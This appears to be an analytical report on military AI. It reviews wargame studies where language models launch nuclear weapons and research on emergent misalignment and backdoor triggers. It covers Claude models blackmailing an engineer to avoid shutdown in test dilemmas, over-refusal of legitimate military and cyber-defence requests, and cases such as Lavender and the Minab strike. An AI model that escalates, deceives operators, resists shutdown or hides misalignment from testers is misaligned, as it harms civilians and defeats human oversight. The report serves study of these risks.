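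Touchent's main finding is that language can affect whether a model launches nuclear weapons. Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs in which it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent kept the instructions in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. An instruction unrelated to a model's goals or limits can thus change how often it launches nuclear weapons by more than 50 percentage points. A military that tested its AI with one set of instructions could therefore be badly wrong about how it would behave with another.

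### Countries, personalities and priorities

Nuclear use was far rarer when models simply recommended a course of action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and could do nothing, threaten conventional or nuclear force, or use either. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, though some recommended a nuclear threat in more than 20%.

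The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure is the share of whole games that included nuclear use. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. A chance of about 9% per decision would produce Payne's 95%.

Jensen and colleagues also varied the country the model advised while keeping the crisis the same. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

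A country's name could affect a model's idea of its goals, its limits or both. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which is a limit. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a model that has learned this strategy may be following it rather than showing a preference of its own. The experiment therefore can't separate a change in goals from a change in limits. The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

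An older experiment varied the players' personalities and priorities. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play 48 games as teams advising the American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. It made no significant difference whether the models simulated pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". Payne similarly found that each model kept its own style whether it played the cautious president or the erratic premier.

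The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. Including them in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to let an AI weapon operate fully automatically, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. All three models became harsher even though any official might approve these goals and one of them was to avoid escalation. Telling the models to imitate a sociopath had no clear effect. A state might therefore fail to give an AI aggressive preferences if it only described a harsh character, but produce them unintentionally with an ordinary briefing.

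This is also the only one of these studies that compared the models with human decisions in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the experts. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. The experts are an imperfect stand-in for cautious human judgment because their choices had no real consequences.

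### Models with little or no safety training

One early study allows a comparison between a model with safety training and one without it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model play eight imaginary nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a short history and goals that sometimes conflicted with its neighbors'. The models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and weren't told that they were in a simulation.

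Four of the five models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind of answers those people prefer. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without that training. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the scenario that started without a conflict, about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear attacks, compared with none for GPT-4 and at most 0.21% for the other three.

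GPT-4-Base never had safeguards, so its results don't show the effect of removing them. The training that adds safeguards also teaches a model to follow instructions. Without it, GPT-4-Base may have picked actions more or less at random from a list that included nuclear war. Rivera and colleagues also had to leave the record of past actions out of its prompt, because it couldn't read as much text as the other models. Violent non-nuclear attacks made up 5.65% of its actions, compared with at most 2.58% for any other model, but either missing safety training or near-random choice could produce that difference. On a score that added up actions weighted by severity, GPT-4-Base averaged 19.1, slightly below the 20.9 of GPT-3.5, which took about twice as many actions.

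A follow-up study somewhat supports the idea that GPT-4-Base was mostly confused. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the game with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that can follow instructions but has had little safety training. They expected it to escalate quickly, but only about one in 400 of its actions was nuclear, close to the rate for the trained models in the original study, and its average severity score was just 6.4. This hints that weak safety training alone doesn't lead to a 7% rate of nuclear attacks, though the two games weren't identical and the models differ in many other ways.

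Elbaum and Panter then instructed the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting. The severity score fell by 57% and the nuclear attacks stopped, although there had been only about six in the ten original games. The nations had the same stated goals as before, and the nuclear option was still available. A more general instruction to think about risks and rewards lowered the score by 28%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other goals under the de-escalation instruction, and anyone can easily add or delete such a short instruction.

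### Do trained habits work as limits?

GPT-5.2's restraint in the tournament looks like a strong preference rather than a limit, since it weakened once a deadline made defeat certain. Payne suspects that training on human feedback in effect gave the model a high threshold for escalation, but can't prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint past that threshold. It described its campaign of nuclear strikes as avoiding population centers, and it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

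Claude's behavior looked more like the result of a limit. It threatened nuclear attacks on cities in 64% of its games but never carried one out, with or without a deadline. That limit doesn't seem to apply everywhere, though. In Touchent's game, a later version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, eliminated the other country in 97% of the runs in which it was losing badly. The later version may be different, or a board game may not trigger whatever stopped the earlier one.

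The board game did get past another trained habit, refusing to answer. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused, Claude Sonnet in particular. When Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models played. Of these simulations, this one comes closest to removing a safeguard, and it only changed how the decision was presented. Once the models stopped refusing, the launch rate for a side that was already winning ranged from 0% for Opus to 100% for GPT-5.2. Removing the refusal made little difference in a model with no inclination to launch, but it would matter a great deal in a model that had one.

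The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects such as homes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models respect this limit without further controls. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama carried out an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

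Drinkall also scored the civilian casualties that each attack would cause. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A working limit on attacking civilian objects would have prevented any such attacks, however the crisis developed. The models instead seem to have weighed harm to civilians against other aims and become more willing to accept it as the fighting went on. The results show that the models' training didn't supply the missing limit, but not why the models chose those targets, because Drinkall compared different models and regions without varying the models' goals.

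None of these experiments tested one model with the same goal both with and without an enforced ban on nuclear weapons. League and Dawson could easily add that comparison to their proposed test. In half of the runs, a filter like Arkin's governor would sit between the model and the game and reject every nuclear move. If the players settled their dispute in those runs, the missing limit would be enough to explain the nuclear wars. If they kept fighting as hard as the filter allowed, the ban would have made the war less destructive, but the goal would still be causing it.

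## Tests of altered models: what each change does to judgment

The crisis simulations mostly compared models that differed in many ways at once. A more direct test is to retrain one model and give the old and new versions the same questions. Researchers have done this for both values and refusals, though almost always with civilian models. Their results help to show whether someone can change a model's values without changing its refusals, or the reverse. This question is specific to language models because their values and refusals are stored in the same weights.

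### Harmful training that spreads

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known of these experiments. The team retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The team, which first released the result in February 2025, called the effect emergent misalignment. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

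Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to slip flaws past an unsuspecting user may be learning to act like someone who harms people.

Experiments on the models' internal workings support this explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a tool to break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found one, which they called a "toxic persona", in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026),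 in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

None of these experiments tested an AI that a state had trained to value hurting its enemies, so it is hard to say how the results apply to one. If such training strengthens the same villainous features, the AI might also mislead its own officers. But stories contain plenty of soldiers who are ruthless to the enemy and loyal to their own side, and training on the flawed code did little harm when someone had a legitimate reason to ask for it. Aggression might therefore spread less if the training examples present it as obedience to lawful orders.

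### Which models, and which behaviors

Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Wang and colleagues got similar results in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and math. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice.

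Researchers also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by having a grader reward it for wrong answers, without showing it any bad answers to copy, and the misalignment still spread. A military could train a planning AI in a similar way, by rewarding the outcomes it wants in simulated battles. Rewarding harsh outcomes might change more than the AI's choice of targets, even if nobody had written a harsh example.

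The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested eight kinds of behavior, from deception to abusive language, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they define the shift as

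Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A model that goes from 50% to 75% has a shift of 0.5, because it got worse by 25 of a possible 50 percentage points. The table shows results for four of the eight models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
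| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The results for Ministral and Qwen, at the two ends of the table, need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehavior may be incompetence. Qwen has an unusual design, and the training method could adjust only some of its parts, so another method might change it more. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset and used other language models to grade the answers.

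Deception is the most worrying result for a military, because an officer who reviews an AI's proposals needs honest reports from it. Gemma hardly changed on most behaviors but became much more deceptive. However, the models were already deceptive at rates of 46% to 70% on these questions before the training, so the rates had less room to rise than the shifts might suggest.

A short test can miss such changes. Domingues and colleagues also gave the retrained models the eight questions that Betley's team had used. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% still differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, even though their answers had become more discriminatory.

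Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when they asked for a format closer to the training examples. Some models that had seemed normal in conversation gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as computer code. The team also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. A military AI with altered values might seem normal in an interview and behave differently when it fills in a strike order.

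Attempts to contain the damage have had limited success. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, hoping a model would learn the narrow task and stay well behaved elsewhere, but found no schedule that clearly did better. The damage can also pass to other models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the filtered lists could still make it misaligned. A contractor that used an aggressive AI to generate training data for a logistics assistant might therefore unintentionally pass on that aggression.

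### Good training that stays narrow

Training in restraint does not always spread as widely as bad training can. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

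But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues had better results from training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This matched the earlier improvement with 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

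Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversation, and that it did not carry over well to tasks in which the model used software tools. A military planning assistant connected to maps and sensor feeds would be doing such tasks. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A contractor that gave the model a new name and a military role might therefore make it behave worse, even without retraining it.

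Good training can spread beyond its subject, as bad training can. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and suppressed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. Harmless examples from an unrelated subject worked too. The original model had been well behaved, so this training may have restored old habits, which could be easier than creating new ones. The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which some fixes only hid the misalignment, so that the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained a trigger.

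A state therefore can't assume that aggressive training will affect only how the AI treats enemies, or that training on practice scenarios will keep it cautious in a crisis they didn't cover.

### Refusals are a poor copy of caution

Many of a model's refusals are bad judgments, and removing those would do less harm to its judgment. Veterans wrote the test questions used by FitzGerald and colleagues and chose things soldiers need to know, yet 28 of the 31 public models answered fewer than half of them. Soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics, for example, to defend themselves against them. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse legitimate questions in "time-critical and dangerous situations". They imply that refusals could get soldiers killed, but the study counted refusals and did not measure their effects.

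Further training on military material alone did not make one OpenAI model answer more of the veterans' questions. EdgeRunner's version answered 3%, the same share as the original. Reasoning before replying doesn't necessarily increase the share answered either. One version of xAI's Grok 4.1 answered 58.1% when it replied immediately and 16.6% when it reasoned first.

Removing refusals from EdgeRunner's model made it answer far more of the questions, but also made it somewhat less accurate on other tasks. Those tasks covered subjects such as combat medicine and logistics, so they don't show whether the model became more willing to recommend force.

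FitzGerald and colleagues want developers to build military models without the training that causes these refusals, but to keep other safety behaviors that don't interfere with a mission. Their benchmark can't show whether a developer has kept those behaviors, because all of its questions are legitimate. A model that would also help to plan a massacre could get a perfect score.

Refusals also hinder cyber defense. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make a system more secure, 34.3% for requests to analyze malicious software, and zero for harmless-sounding requests to read system logs.

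Words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", made a refusal 2.72 times as likely. The models also seemed to refuse more often when told that the work was authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Requests that mention authorization may also be more sensitive in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote them without it. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself caused much of the difference. The researchers think the models may treat a claim of authorization as a trick, since people who want to misuse a model often make one.

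A cautious officer would ask who wants the information, why, and on whose authority. These models reacted to how dangerous a request sounded, and they refused more often when the user stated their authorization. The three models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an automated agent may fail during a cyberattack. Attackers can avoid the problem by choosing software that never refuses.

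### Knowing the law and following it

A military might think it safe to remove a model's refusals if the model still knew the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* tests that knowledge with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

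Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Refusals were rare, partly because reviewers had removed violent content to avoid triggering them. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger some.

The benchmark measures knowledge of the rules, not caution. A model that answers that no attack may ever harm a civilian gets the question about the 15 civilians wrong, though an official could reasonably call off an attack that the law allows. A high score also doesn't mean a model will follow the rules. GPT-4o shared the top score in *ARMOR 2025* but was also one of the models that attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's simulated crises. The unaltered model was therefore already some distance from cautious human judgment.

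*ARMOR 2025* proposes putting a separate program between the model and the user to check each answer against military rules and send doubtful cases to a person. Like Arkin's governor, this program would be outside the model, so it would remain in place after a developer had trained the model's refusals away. It could also block an unlawful plan without blocking a medic's question about wounds.

### Changing one without the other

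Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained not to refuse harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The other models complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. So a model's values and its refusals can change largely independently.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only on a few subjects. In one, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, its misalignment spread about as widely as the ordinary GPT-4o's did after the same training.

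A test of refusals alone could miss a change in values. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, each model's average refusal rate changed by no more than 6.3 percentage points, even when its behavior became much worse. An inspector who checked only that a military AI still refused forbidden requests might pass one that had learned to deceive its operators.

The separation isn't complete, however. When Wang and colleagues used rewards to train o3-mini to give bad answers, misalignment spread substantially more in a version without safety training than in the ordinary one. They suggest that a model's starting behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it copies examples. A military that removed an AI's refusals and then rewarded it for aggression might therefore change the AI's values more than if it had kept the refusals. This evidence comes from one small reasoning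 model and four subject areas, and the version without safety training still refused some requests.

### Two patterns of mistakes

The two changes lead to different mistakes. An AI with aggressive preferences judges every option by the wrong standard, even those its orders permit. It may rank targets badly, describe an ambiguous radar track as a threat, or leave the mildest plan out of a briefing. Rules of engagement don't cover most of these choices. An AI with sound goals and no limits gets most of them right. It goes wrong when its goals leave out something important, its information is false, or someone gives it an order it should refuse.

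In an invented set of 100 border incidents, the state would do better to hold than to carry out a limited strike, by a margin spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. An aggressive AI that adds a bonus of 5 points for the strike attacks in the 50 incidents where the margin is smaller than that. The state loses an average of 2.5 points in each, or 125 in total. An AI with the state's goals and no limits normally holds in all 100. But if a false report or a reckless order leads it to strike a city in one of them, the state loses 43 points, based on the scores from the seized border post (−2 for holding and −45 for striking a city).

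On these numbers, three mistaken strikes on cities would do about as much damage as 50 unnecessary limited strikes. This comparison would change if a limited strike could start a war, or if the state had underestimated the harm of destroying a city. Testers are also more likely to find frequent faults than rare ones. If they tried 100 incidents at random, they would almost certainly notice an AI that attacked half the time, but they would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that appears once in every hundred incidents.

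Testers are more likely to detect a missing limit if they give the AI a forbidden order and see whether it obeys. Aggressive preferences are harder to test directly, because each permitted choice, such as a single recommendation to strike, may look defensible by itself. The bias becomes clear only when someone compares many recommendations with what careful officers would have decided. A model that has become deceptive may also give misleading reasons for its choices.

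### Few tests of military models

Much of the evidence on altered values comes from chatbots that learned to give bad advice or write unsafe code. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most military tests use models that nobody has altered for war. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models on military decisions. In 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 an oral exam in strategy, and no examiner failed any of them. FitzGerald and colleagues tested three military models for refusals and knowledge, but not for whether the models valued harsher outcomes.

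Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that ordinary company tests take place in controlled, static settings and reveal little about how a system behaves under time pressure in a military hierarchy. These tests also don't properly measure how people under stress work with AI, including whether they rely on it too much.

Drinkall, who tested the public Llama 3.1, warns that such results don't predict how private systems adapted for military use behave. One such system is Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by retraining Meta's Llama 3 to analyze adversaries and propose courses of action.

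## What military operations show about loosened limits

Militaries rarely publish tests of their own targeting software, but reporters and inspectors have documented operations in which a state loosened its limits without changing its aims. The most complete record comes from Israel's war in Gaza.

### Twenty civilians per strike

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, Israeli military leaders changed the rules of engagement. Mid-ranking officers could now approve strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters, and were allowed to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation, revealed the order. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and confirmed what the orders said with officers who knew their content.

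Israeli protocols define four levels of risk, which allow zero, up to five, up to ten, or up to 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. They sometimes accepted a risk to five people, and rarely to ten or more. The new order made 20 the standard. On October 8 the leadership also capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day, but it dropped the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers could have mistaken the cap for a quota.

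Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the militia Palestinian Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. In 2014, officers called two neighbors and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before they destroyed it, and everyone escaped. The 2023 order made these warning shots optional. Three days after the order, a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' home without warning and killed him and 20 members of his family.

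Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. The leadership began to tighten the rules in November by requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat. But the limits remained looser than before the war.

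Other reports give similar numbers. In a Washington Post story carried by the NZ Herald, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military said the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant. The story also cites the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which put the later limit at about 15 civilians for a low-ranking militant. These reports may not be fully independent, since some soldiers may have spoken to more than one organization.

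### Lavender and the 20-second check

The new rules made tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters possible targets, but Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked them. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes the software used to identify them. Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. When officers ran short of targets, they lowered the rating needed to count as a militant. At the lower settings, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defense workers.

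Moving this cutoff changed who could become a target without changing how the software scored anyone. Separately, a source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data used to produce the scores labeled some employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry as Hamas operatives. This distorted the pattern the software used to identify fighters through an error in its information, rather than a change in its values or limits.

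About two weeks into the war, officers manually checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The military then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man.

At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. Kingsley's team describes a more careful check, tracing the phones of a building's known residents, that could take over an hour for a single strike. At an hour per target, checking the whole list would take one person roughly 18 years of working time, so officers had to choose between checking properly and using the whole list.

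If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The true number could be higher, because lowering the cutoff would normally add more mistakes. The 20-second check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a son or brother carrying a militant's phone.

Checks varied between units. According to Kingsley, some officers confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

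The limit on civilian deaths also depended on an estimate of how many civilians were present. Officers often made it by dividing Gaza into 620 sectors, using phone activity to judge what share of each sector's residents had left, and assuming the same share had left the target building. In November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a house where 52 people were sheltering in a largely empty neighborhood, and killed at least 42 of them, according to two survivors. The phone method would have suggested that only a handful were inside, and a limit of 20, or even five, could not protect people the estimate had missed.

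Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### The Israeli military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies that Lavender selects targets. It says the same of Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects to investigate. In its account, a human analyst identifies each target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Regulations forbid analysts from relying on either tool alone, and officers must assess the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

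In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with that reply. In the lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI center described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said it had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021.

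Much of the remaining disagreement may arise because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the anonymous officers describe what they and their colleagues did under pressure to produce targets. The military also acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, but insisted that it still followed the law. The evidence that the limits changed is therefore strong, but the evidence for the most cursory checks comes from a small number of unnamed sources.

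### Fewer people to protect civilians

In the United States, the Pentagon weakened the offices that help commanders avoid harming civilians, without announcing a new limit on civilian deaths. Its inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) examined a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. The secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but by then the department had ended funding for a civilian-harm database, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

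The inspector general concluded that the department may no longer comply with its policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. Some of the failures began before the cuts, when 15 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people and the steering committee gave poor guidance. The under secretary for policy agreed with parts of the report but rejected its recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

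According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Meanwhile, the center developed an AI assistant that analyzes information about civilians near military operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%.

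If that saving applied to all of the center's work, nine people with the assistant could produce 7.5 times as many assessments as 40 people without it. But the figure measures only speed in an exercise, not whether the assessments were accurate or led a commander to change a plan. One defense official said a related tool gave civilians better protection.

Cutting these staff can make the remaining limits less effective, even though it doesn't make any forbidden attack lawful. Arkin's ethical governor could block an attack on a cemetery only if someone had labeled the site as a cemetery in its data. Officials also need information after a strike to find out whether their precautions worked. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran, although Airwars had recorded hundreds of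 incidents.

That month, however, Cooper told his subordinate leaders in a memo that protecting civilians was a central part of their job, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). He wrote that obeying the law of war "is not a constraint on our lethality".

### The school in Minab

The most closely examined AI-assisted strike of 2026 took place on February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

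American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Arkin had kept the software that proposed an attack separate from the software that judged it. Here, one system contributed to both tasks, although people still had to approve the strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target.

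Early accounts put little blame on AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data, and that the school building had once been part of a neighboring Iranian base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error, and Just Security noted that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause. In July, sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

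In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. A Chinese summary of the findings, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that American analysts had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

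The ban on attacking schools was still in force, but it didn't prevent the strike because the planners believed the building was military. Better software might have caught the error, as might an analyst with time to look at a recent photograph that showed a soccer field and brightly painted walls. The staffing cuts make Minab partly a case of weakened safeguards, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI preferred a harsher outcome than its operators did.

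### The 2026 targeting doctrine

A revised American doctrine on how forces choose and strike targets points toward a looser limit on the use of AI itself. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 but did not publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported on them in June.

SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a technology company's article, treats the doctrine as having already moved commanders from approving strikes to supervising strikes that AI initiates. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), supports a weaker reading. According to the summary, humans still initiate action under current rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. It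 also suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems.

Replacing required approval with a veto would change what happens when officers are too busy to decide. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes an hour and an officer has time to examine 20. The other 80 don't happen if every strike needs approval, but they go ahead unexamined if the officer only has a veto. The officer's values, the software's goals and the law of war could be the same in both cases.

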